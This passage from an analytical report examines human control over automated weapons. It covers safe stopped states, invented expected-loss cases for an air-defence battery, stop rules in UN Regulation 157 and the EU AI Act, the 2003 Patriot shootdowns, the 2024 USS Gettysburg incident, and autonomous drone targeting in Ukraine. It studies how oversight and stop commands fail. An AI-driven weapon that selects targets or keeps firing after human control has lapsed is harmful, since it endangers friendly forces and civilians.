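### A safe stopped state

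A stopped state is safe if the system can remain in it without further commands and without endangering anyone. This definition does not cover the harm of losing the system's services. The airfield battery is harmless with its launchers locked, even though this leaves the airfield exposed. Losing the use of a loitering munition for an hour may do no harm, but the munition will fall on a town if the crew cuts its power while it is overhead.

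| System | What a simple "off" could leave behind | A safer stopped state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air-defence battery | Loaded launchers that a restart could release | Launchers locked; radar and display still running |
| Loitering munition | A live warhead that falls or circles until its fuel runs out | Warhead disarmed; munition lands or destroys itself in an empty area chosen beforehand |
| Uncrewed boat carrying explosives | A drifting bomb in a shipping lane | Explosives disarmed; boat anchored, lit and reporting its position |
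| Decision-support software | Proposals that other units have already received | Every proposal since the fault began withdrawn or marked as doubtful |

The effects of a fault in decision-support software are easy to overlook after it is switched off, because nothing is visibly still moving. If a program starts making errors on Monday and staff switch it off on Wednesday, the target lists it produced in between remain in use until someone recalls them.

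Some systems cannot stop safely at once. For example, a munition may need four minutes to fly clear of a town. Suspension then starts with a short period of operation under the tightest available limits, in which the munition may navigate but may not arm itself or choose a target. Testers should measure how long a system takes to reach a safe stopped state from each phase of a mission. They should also measure how long that state lasts, since a stopped boat's anchor can drag and the battery that powers its lights will run down.

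### Three raids on the airfield

The following three cases and all their numbers are invented. The airfield battery is in automatic mode, so it fires at whatever the software identifies as hostile unless the operator objects. The stop command has just failed, so the required human control has lapsed. The crew can leave automatic fire on, require the operator to approve each engagement, or suspend use of the battery. Every friendly aircraft has five people aboard, and each hostile drone that the battery does not engage kills an average of 0.2 people. The drones fly at 50 metres per second, which gives one operator time to decide on four that arrive together.

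In Case A, six hostile drones approach, and each one that gets through kills 0.2 people on average. There is a 2 percent chance that a friendly aircraft is also in the area. The software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a hostile one 5 percent of the time, and shooting one down would kill five people. Automatic fire therefore leads to 0.02 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.005 expected deaths. With individual approval, the operator has no time for two of the drones, which leads to 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 expected deaths. Under suspension, all six get through, which leads to 6 × 0.2 = 1.2.

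**Case B.** A single contact appears, equally likely to be friendly or hostile. Automatic fire has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.125. With operator approval, the operator has all 55 seconds for this contact, enough to turn the camera and call the control tower, and makes the same mistake only 0.5 percent of the time, so the expected loss is about 0.013. Suspension has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

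**Case C.** The contact is the same as in case B, but identification has failed for both the software and the operator, so each would mistake a friendly aircraft for a hostile one 60 percent of the time. The expected loss from firing is 0.5 × 0.6 × 5 = 1.5, whoever makes the decision, while the expected loss from suspension is still 0.1.

| Average lives lost | Automatic fire | Individual approval | Suspension |
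| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: six drones, friendly aircraft unlikely | **0.005** | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| B: one contact, friendly or hostile | 0.125 | **0.013** | 0.1 |
| C: as B, with identification broken | 1.5 | 1.5 | **0.1** |

These sums leave out the opposite mistake, in which the battery takes a hostile drone for a friendly aircraft and lets it pass. At the same error rates, including it would add about 0.06 to the total for automatic fire in case A and would not change the best option in any of the cases.

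Each option is best in one of the three cases, for a different reason. In case A, the operator runs out of time, and a friendly aircraft is so unlikely that careful examination prevents very little harm. In case B, the operator has time and better information than the software. In case C, the operator has enough time but no better information than the software, so returning the decision to a person achieves nothing.

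In cases B and C, the crew should fire only if the error rate is below 4 percent, because at that rate firing would lose 0.5 × 0.04 × 5 = 0.1 lives, the same as suspension. The software's 5 percent is slightly above this limit, the operator's 0.5 percent is far below it, and 60 percent is far above it. A tired operator who made the mistake 5 percent of the time would do no better than the software, so the crew should then hold fire in case B too.

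The result also depends on what else protects the airfield. If everyone can reach a shelter and the expected deaths per drone fall from 0.2 to 0.02, suspension leads to 0.01 expected deaths in case B, which is slightly better than approval. Building shelters may therefore do as much to make suspension acceptable as any software change.

Case A does not justify leaving automatic fire on whenever doing so seems likely to reduce losses. The battery's requirements include a working stop command, and without one the battery no longer counts as operator-supervised under the American directive. A force that wants this option should have it tested and approved beforehand as a separate mode with a time limit. The 0.005 figure applies to only one raid. If the crew forgets to switch the mode off and 20 friendly aircraft come in to land the next day, a 5 percent error rate means the battery will shoot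 down one of them on average.

A second operator with a second console would change the answer in case A. Together, the two can decide on eight drones, so none of the six gets through for lack of time. Suppose that, in 12 seconds and without the camera, each operator mistakes a friendly aircraft for a hostile one 3 percent of the time. The expected loss with approval is then 0.02 × 0.03 × 5 = 0.003, a little less than with automatic fire. The advantage is so small that the operators would lose it if they let a drone through in more than one raid in a hundred, perhaps because each thought the other was dealing with it. They need a rule for dividing up the targets and practice in using it.

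A cleared sector can achieve the same with one operator. Suppose air traffic control has closed the eastern approach to all friendly aircraft, and at least two of the six drones come from the east. The battery could fire automatically only in that sector, while the operator approves shots at the remaining drones, at most four. In the east, limits set in advance would replace supervision. This works only if friendly aircraft stay out of the sector. A damaged aircraft without a radio might cross it on the shortest way home, so automatic fire should end as soon as anyone reports a friendly aircraft missing.

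### What the sum cannot decide

The sum in the three cases counts every life equally, but Article 57 requires expected harm to civilians to be weighed against military advantage. It therefore matters whether the five people in the aircraft are the crew of a military helicopter or passengers on a civilian flight. Their lives may not carry the same legal weight as those in the barracks.

Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and saving lives elsewhere does not release them from this duty. If a hostile drone in case C would kill ten people instead of 0.2, suspension would lead to 5 deaths on average and firing to 1.5, or 4.5 after adding deaths from the hostile drones that the battery would let pass. Firing would therefore lead to fewer expected deaths, even though nobody can identify the contact and it is as likely as not to be friendly. A commander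 who fired for that reason alone would have a hard time explaining how the crew had verified the target.

Case A has a similar problem. If a friendly aircraft were certain to be in the area, automatic fire would cause 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 expected deaths, still fewer than the 0.4 for individual approval. But a crew that knows about an aircraft can often find it, warn it or keep one sector free of fire. The table has no column for these precautions, although the law may require them.

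The estimates are also easy to manipulate. An officer who wants to keep automatic fire on in case B can make suspension look worse by estimating that a hostile drone would take 0.3 lives on average instead of 0.2. Approval remains the best option by a wide margin, so a reviewer can trust that result more than one that a small change in the estimates would reverse.

A force preparing its responses can still use such sums to help choose among them, provided its lawyers and commanders first rule out every option that would be unlawful in the circumstances.

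### Automated lane keeping

Some civil rules specify what happens when control fails. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake a car for long periods without input from the driver. These systems may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty collection lists 57 parties.

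The system has to check itself for failures at all times and monitor whether the driver is available. When it approaches the limit of what it can handle, it issues a "transition demand", a request that the driver take over. Reasons include foreseeable events, such as reaching the driver's motorway exit, and others such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. Any screen the driver was using for other activities switches off at once. If the driver does not take over during the transition phase, or if the system or the car fails severely, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which can bring it to a stop. The driver can override the system at any time.

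The transition demand is a form of reduced autonomy, and the manoeuvre that follows is a suspension. The regulation therefore puts reduced autonomy first and suspension second, and the vehicle stops if the driver does not respond. By contrast, a weapon designed to fire unless someone objects will fire if no one responds.

Several details of the UN regulation would be useful to a weapon designer:

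- A transition demand must not itself endanger anyone.
- The car has to operate the wipers, lights and demister so that the driver can see when taking over. A weapon console could likewise point its camera at the contact before it asks for a decision.
- The regulation accepts that the system may be unable to avoid some collisions, but even then the system may not switch itself off. A designer therefore cannot pass the hardest moments to a driver who has no time to react.
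- The system may drive faster than 60 kilometres per hour only if it can also change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

The speed rule ties how much autonomy a system is allowed to how safe it is once stopped. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a version history, lists the 130 km/h limit and the provisions on lane changes in the same set of amendments, from January 2023. A force could apply the same principle by letting a munition search over a town only if it can reach an empty landing area from every point on its route.

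Even on a motorway, a stopped car is not perfectly safe. It may stop anywhere from an emergency lane to its own lane of travel, where other traffic may hit it, which is why the regulation uses the term "minimum risk". The regulation also normally bars the car from starting a lane change in the first three seconds of the manoeuvre, with exceptions such as when the hard shoulder is about to end.

The sequence suits a loitering munition or a surveillance drone, which can request a decision and, if none comes, disarm and leave. It suits the airfield battery much less well because, unlike a car stopped on the hard shoulder, the battery may be under attack when it stops operating.

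A separate rule, UN Regulation 171, covers systems that only assist the driver. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these systems do not completely take over the driving task, so the driver remains responsible. Responsibility changes in a similar way when a weapon crew drops from automatic fire to decision support, and the console should make that change unmistakable.

The UN's forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must argue in a safety case that their system is safe enough, and they need a safety management system. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the rules create a shared method for validating such vehicles.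 GlobalAutoRegs gives the regulation the number 185 and reports that the final revision before adoption was still changing the requirements for fallback, meaning what the vehicle does when it cannot continue. A driverless vehicle cannot return the decision to a person in the car, so the outcome depends on how well it can stop by itself. A weapon that nobody supervises also depends on its own ability to stop.

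The Council of the European Union listed Regulation 157 among the regulations that the forum might amend at the same meeting, in June 2026, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has two provisions on stopping systems that it classes as high-risk. One concerns how the system is designed, and the other places a duty on the organisation that uses it.

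The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the design rule, requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. As appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". The article thus explicitly links human override to the state in which the system stops, unlike the military rules of the United States, Britain and NATO. It does not define a safe state or limit how long the system may take to reach one.

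Article 14 also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify a remote biometric identification, such as a face recognised at a distance, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. For a weapon, two separate checks would help in case B but not in case C, where both people would see the same bad data.

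The European Commission's *Article 26*, paragraph 5, requires an organisation to suspend use of a system if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk, as the Act defines it, even when used according to the instructions. The organisation must also inform the provider or distributor and the supervising authority without undue delay. It does not have to wait for an accident or prove that the system is faulty, and the paragraph does not include continued use in a reduced mode as an alternative.

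Article 26's suspension rule is reasonable for a program that sorts job applications, since staff can read the applications themselves for a week. It is harder to follow when people are depending on the system. A hospital using one to monitor patients would need nurses or another device to take over before it stopped using the system, and Article 26 has no provision for the time until they do. The article also sets no conditions for resuming use.

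Paragraph 5 covers systems that may be dangerous even when the user follows the instructions. The text does not clearly require an organisation to suspend a system that works as designed but whose trained overseer is absent, even though the organisation has then broken its separate duty to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority and support. The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI has a similar gap.

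None of this binds armed forces in their use of weapons. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* quotes Article 2(3), which excludes AI systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives as one reason that public international law governs the defence policy of the Union and its members. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a military airfield shares a drone-detection program with a neighbouring civilian airport, the Act could apply to the airport's use because it is not exclusively military.

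Civilian organisations do not have to comply with either article yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already in use by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It will therefore be some time before anyone can observe how organisations apply the duty to suspend.

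An armed force could still adopt the low threshold in Article 26 for faults that several units may share. If one battery's stop command fails because of a software update, every battery with the same update is suspect, including those whose checks still look normal. Their crews have not detected a lapse, so the six questions would not lead them to act. Under a rule like Article 26, reason to suspect the update would be enough to take it out of use everywhere. The other batteries may be defending people, so the force should first let each return to the previous software version, if that version's stop command passed its tests, and suspend only those that cannot do so.

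## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Commanders then changed how Patriot batteries operated, but ten days later Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The six questions can be tested on these events because American forces knew of a failure, responded without switching the system off, and then shot down another aircraft. None of the investigations attributes either loss to AI.

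### Two modes with little in between

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the two shootdowns.

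The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and software is more likely to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to run the engagement step by step. After the war, the Army trusted the mode. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, but says the warning had no effect.

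His main criticism of automatic mode is that it gives operators very few chances to influence an engagement, so a crew that needs help with ballistic missiles has to hand almost everything over to the system.

### The Tornado on 23 March

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in London, the date American accounts use). The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery sent a coded radio request for identification (identification friend or foe, or IFF) and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide,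 and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

The summary does not state which mode the battery was in. It describes the crew as launching the missile, which suggests a human decision, but Hawley's account implies that Patriot units were using automatic mode at the time. In either mode, a person had roughly a minute to prevent the launch.

That is five times as long as the hypothetical airfield operator needs, but this crew had very little information to examine. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the machine was making the decisions.

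The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form, was working, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault. The board thought a power failure was the most likely explanation, and found that some power failures may not trigger a warning in the cockpit. Aircrews had a procedure for IFF failure, but they could follow it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

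If a headquarters link and a second means of identification count as control requirements, control had lapsed before the Tornado appeared. A force that required them before firing in self-defence would have told this battery to hold fire against apparent anti-radiation missiles until the missing equipment and codes arrived. The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

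### Launchers in standby

After the Tornado was lost, according to Hawley, Patriot units were ordered to put their launchers in standby. The system could stay in automatic mode and keep tracking and classifying objects, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley believes commanders wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

No public official report confirms this order. The British summary does not mention it, and neither does the 2005 summary by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The Board's full report is classified. The evidence for the order is mainly Hawley's account from fourteen years later, though he had unusually good access and an official description of the second shootdown partly supports him.

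By the definitions used here, the standby order was a temporary hold on an unchanged automatic mode, rather than reduced autonomy or a suspension of fire. It was meant to reduce autonomy by returning one decision to a person, but that decision concerned the launchers and not any particular target. Once a launcher was ready, the software could choose and attack a target as before. The order worked like a suspension of fire while the launchers were in standby, but there is no sign that it set conditions for resuming, such as a fresh check of whatever the radar was tracking.

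### The F/A-18 on 2 April

Two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts a summary by US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war. One Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which recorded the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the troops it protected. The reports seemed to confirm each other, and the operators at all three sites became "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

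The tactical director at the battalion's command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of an NBC report from the same week, quotes the summary, in which the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and two missiles were launched. The summary adds that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, without naming them. The summary's wording fits Hawley's version better than the Post's.

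The public accounts do not give the time available before launch, but there was almost none afterwards. Navy officials told the father of the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, that White radioed that he could see two missiles and that they destroyed his aircraft less than ten seconds later. An Army board nevertheless recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. Ten seconds is very little time for someone to realise that a launcher had fired unexpectedly, doubt a track that three sites had accepted, and send a command that took effect. Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted, so it seems nobody followed the board's recommendation.

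### Where the investigations disagree

The Defense Science Board (2005) examined both shootdowns, while the British board examined only the Tornado. Hawley concentrated on people and software.

| Subject | British board | Defense Science Board | Hawley |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identification equipment | The Tornado's IFF had failed; the battery had no Mode 1 codes | Mode 4 performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises | Not his main subject |
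| Classification by the system | The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were far too broad for the threat from Iraq | Software and displays suited heavy missile attacks, not this war | The software could not handle ambiguous cases; interference produced a false track |
| Training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, with little practice on false alarms | Crews learned to trust the software | Too short, and based on rote drills |
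| Command links | The battery lacked the wider air picture | Air-defence systems shared little data; a battery could be "very much alone" | The director's order had an effect that the director did not intend |

The American and British accounts of the Tornado shootdown differ most on how much to blame the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but judged the rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft and listed seven other contributory factors. The British account is more useful for setting requirements, because aircraft equipment will sometimes fail and a battery needs another safeguard against firing on friendly aircraft.

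The accounts also differ on what the operators saw on 2 April. Central Command concluded that they mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. According to Hawley, radar interference created a track where there was no object, and the interceptor flew there, switched on its seeker and found the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. Better IFF might have saved White if Central Command is right, because his aircraft could have answered the signal. On Hawley's account, it would not have changed the decision to fire, because a false track cannot reply and neither can a real missile.

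Other evidence shows that false tracks did occur. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a CBS reporter who visited Patriot command posts described the system showing ballistic missiles that did not exist and mistaking American aircraft for missiles. Once, a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting at the crew not to shoot. The system corrected only some of these errors by itself.

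The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley doubts this is enough, because people are poor at monitoring automation and a system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He found that the Army had added some training on false tracks since 2003 but had hardly lengthened its courses and still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. *Machine Failing* (2024) places more of the blame on how armed forces buy and develop software. Hawley partly agrees, because the Pentagon tests most systems seriously only when it is too late to redesign them.

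### Applying the six questions

The Tornado shootdown was a failure of reliable identification. Commanders could have restored part of this requirement quickly by giving batteries the Mode 1 codes and a link to headquarters, but nobody could repair Mode 4 across the coalition in a few days. The answers to the remaining questions depend on the type of target.

The case for suspending fire against anti-radiation missiles was strong. The Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles in this war and could engage anti-radiation missiles only in self-defence. The Defense Science Board's summary mentions no attack by a real anti-radiation missile. Batteries could have held fire against them, or required approval from headquarters, without giving up their main task. Either measure would have addressed the error that killed the Tornado's crew, but not the next error, on 2 April, when the software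 wrongly reported a ballistic missile.

Suspending fire against ballistic missiles would have done more harm. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. Two of the Patriots' eleven engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft, and these killed three people. If all nine interceptions succeeded, shooting saved more lives than it took as long as the missiles would otherwise have killed more than three people in total. Commanders feared chemical warheads, so they would surely have expected more deaths than that. This supports continuing the defence, but not the way the batteries carried it out.

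Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down one in every 20,500. A test programme could easily have missed an error this rare. But there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every Iraqi missile, so even a very low error rate meant that a missile symbol had a substantial chance of marking a friendly aircraft.

The fallback with less autonomy was semi-automatic mode, which Hawley considers too slow for ballistic missiles. If the second battery had been in that mode, readying its launchers would not have fired anything, and the crew would have had to authorise the engagement separately. They might well have done so, given how sure everyone was, but a few more seconds might have shown that the track was false. Asking the six questions would therefore have exposed the weakness of the standby order, but it is uncertain whether it would have saved White. Safe return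 corridors for friendly aircraft, which the Defense Science Board recommended afterwards, would have protected him without slowing the defence, as long as they also kept aircraft away from likely missile paths.

After the second loss, the restrictions became much tighter. Hawley writes that the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence and required specific approval for each engagement. He considers that this took the Patriot out of the fight, since approval would often take longer than a ballistic missile's flight allowed. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, a secondary account, reports that commanders barred fully automatic launcher modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF. Commanders may have done all of these things, but the measures Hawley describes were close to a suspension,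 while those Trench Art lists amount to reduced autonomy.

### The USS Gettysburg in 2024

Some of these failures recurred in December 2024, when the USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s and hit one, whose crew ejected and survived. As in 2003, identification friend or foe (IFF) was unreliable, and operators mistook returning friendly aircraft for incoming missiles, this time anti-ship missiles like those Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing.

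The IFF faults differed, however. The Tornado's equipment probably never answered, whereas the *Gettysburg* had trouble displaying replies and matching them to its other data. TWZ quotes a Navy officer who said the underlying software problem affected ships across the fleet, and another who said more than $55 million had been spent since the incident on fixing the ships' Aegis combat system. The British recommendation to check every aircraft's IFF after take-off would not have caught the *Gettysburg*'s fault, because an aircraft could pass the check and still appear as unknown on the ship.

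The crews had also trained together too little. The *Gettysburg* had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with its strike group and took no part in planning that day's air strikes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists lack of joint training, poor cohesion, and a failure of "forceful backup" (sailors' duty to challenge a colleague's mistake) as contributing causes, and does not mention AI.

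Nothing in the published findings suggests that the ship fired because of a similar confusion over modes, in which someone misunderstood what an order would do. The captain decided to shoot, and the investigation judged that decision wrong given all the information available to him. In 2003, by contrast, both crews acted as the Army had trained them to.

The crews also differed in how much usable information they had. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was cut off from the wider air picture, and on 2 April each site seemed to confirm the others' error. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigation as finding that operators across the *Gettysburg*'s strike group had both "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the incident. More time would have helped them only if someone had used it to challenge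 the captain's understanding of the situation. The investigation also found that the strike group's admiral should have stopped the second shot.

### Stopping, changing mode and resuming

On 2 April the software was already tracking an apparent target while the launchers were in standby, so a person's order to make them ready had the effect of an order to fire. A safer design would return the system from standby in semi-automatic mode and make automatic mode a separate choice. The console could also warn operators, before they make a launcher ready, that the launcher will fire immediately at a particular track.

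This protection takes time, which a crew facing a ballistic missile may not have. Testers can feed a false missile track into the system while the launchers are in standby and have an officer give the usual order to prepare. The procedure has failed if anything fires. Otherwise, testers can use a genuine track to measure the delay and see whether the crew still completes the extra step within the decision window. Officers should also take part without knowing which mode the batteries are in, because not knowing the mode was the mistake in 2003.

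Orders need equally careful wording. "Ready" should never mean "fire", and whoever receives an order to make launchers ready should repeat the current mode and its consequence before carrying it out. That might take three seconds. Where that is too long, the force should treat the order as an order to attack and allow only someone with authority to attack to give it.

The minute between the *Gettysburg*'s two launches was too short for a commander to work out what had gone wrong. A hold on firing must therefore start on the first credible report of fire at a friendly aircraft, even if it is unconfirmed. During a hold, the ship could still have engaged a contact that an independent source, such as a pilot with a clear view, identified as hostile. A false report would leave a gap in the defence, so the force should practise checking reports quickly and resuming fire.

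The tighter rule imposed on the Patriots after White's death avoided that problem only by luck. Hawley notes that the Patriots didn't need to shoot down any more ballistic missiles, so nobody found out how many people would have died because of the delay. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

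## Weapons that continue after contact is lost

When commanders restricted the Patriots in 2003, their orders could still reach the batteries, but enemy radio jamming may cut off a drone over enemy lines within seconds. Armed forces give some weapons more autonomy because they expect to lose contact with them, whereas under the six questions, lost contact is a reason to reduce autonomy or stop. Most of the recent evidence on this tension comes from Ukraine.

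### Guidance for the last part of a flight

A small attack drone usually sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise. Contact often fails near the target, where the enemy has placed its jammers and where a hill or building may block a low-flying drone's signal. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains that both armies jam so heavily along the front in Ukraine that many radio-controlled drones never reach their targets. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot affect, and others relay one another's signals.

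Onboard guidance removes the need for a signal at the end of the flight. The pilot finds a target in the video and marks it. Software follows it from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, even if the radio link fails. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, these systems cover the final 100 to 1,000 metres, or 4 to 40 seconds of flight at an assumed 25 metres per second. Trench Art dates large-scale use to 2025 for short-range quadcopters and to 2026 for fixed-wing drones that strike further behind the front.

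The gain in accuracy seems large. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar, found that autonomous navigation made strikes three to four times as likely to succeed. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes the underlying figures, a rise from 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. These match the study's multiple only if the starting rate was near 20 percent. Part of the gain comes from helping unskilled pilots rather than from overcoming jamming. Even so, a force that wants ten hits needs 50 drones at a success rate of 20 percent and about 14 at 70 percent.

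### Following a target and choosing one

McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* describes a Ukrainian drone that hit a Russian tank in November 2025 after its communications link had failed. A person had selected the tank, and the software flew the final attack. If the link to such a drone fails 500 metres from the target, the pilot cannot abort during the last 20 seconds, but the drone still attacks the target the pilot chose. A drone sent to find any tank in the area, by contrast, is an autonomous weapon. Resistance to jamming does not by itself make a drone autonomous in this sense, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* points out.

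A drone can switch from its marked target to a new one within a few frames of video. Suppose the marked tank drives behind a barn and a tractor comes out on the other side. A tracker that locks on to whatever looks most like the lost object may then follow the tractor, and the drone's log may still show a single attack. A designer can prevent this by making the drone turn away if the lock breaks for more than half a second, or if the object reappears somewhere the tank could not have reached. Testers would have to find the right limits by driving similar vehicles across each other's paths.

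A Ukrainian test in September 2026 shows what officials currently check. According to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, seven companies each had to fly a drone 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Two hits in three attempts were enough, and six companies passed. A drone that hits only half the time would have a 50% chance of passing. The published scenario mentions no second vehicle, so a pass shows that a drone can hold a lock, but not that it will stay on the right vehicle when another gets in the way. The ministry said a human decides when to use the technology.

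Both sides also seem to have drones that choose their own targets, but the evidence is uneven. McAuliffe dates a fully autonomous Russian drone, the V2U, to early 2025. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still said that drones with machine learning generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. An analyst from the same institute now says that Ukraine's Hornet drone can select its own target without a connection, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) repeats an unconfirmed claim that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. McAuliffe mentions reports that autonomous quadcopters used near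 Bakhmut were pre-programmed, in which case they may not have selected any targets themselves.

### The Zaporizhzhia petrol station

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. One failed to get round a nearby building, hit its wall and exploded close to people sheltering there. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

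The New York Times published an investigation of the strike on 24 August. It relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage. The newspaper concluded that operators had sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software chose what to hit on the final approach, most likely propane tanks. The evidence came from the drone's design and from its computer:

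- The drones carried cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none of the group transmitted radio signals.
- Inside two drones, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer that sells from $249. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own.
- Nobody had encrypted the computer, so specialists could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that listed the kinds of object to attack.

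The missing antennas prove little about target selection, because a drone could fly a fixed route without them, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes. The code is much stronger evidence, but it is not clear which drone every part came from. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was readable. But according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. The reporters saw two others that had failed to explode. It is reasonable to infer that the drones in one campaign ran similar software, but this does not establish what happened on the fatal flight. Russia has not publicly confirmed that it uses autonomous targeting. In Rzeczpospolita's account, Bondar's statement that these were the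 first documented civilian deaths from such a Russian drone depends on the findings being right.

The first casualty counts also differed. That evening the regional administration reported two dead and nine wounded, according to RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026), while IrtaFax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви* gave one dead and ten wounded. Russia attacked several petrol stations in the city that day, so some counts may include people wounded in other strikes.

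It is also uncertain how widely Russia was using these drones. Later reports call the system experimental, but three days before the strike, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) quoted an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister as saying that Russia was already using them "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia.

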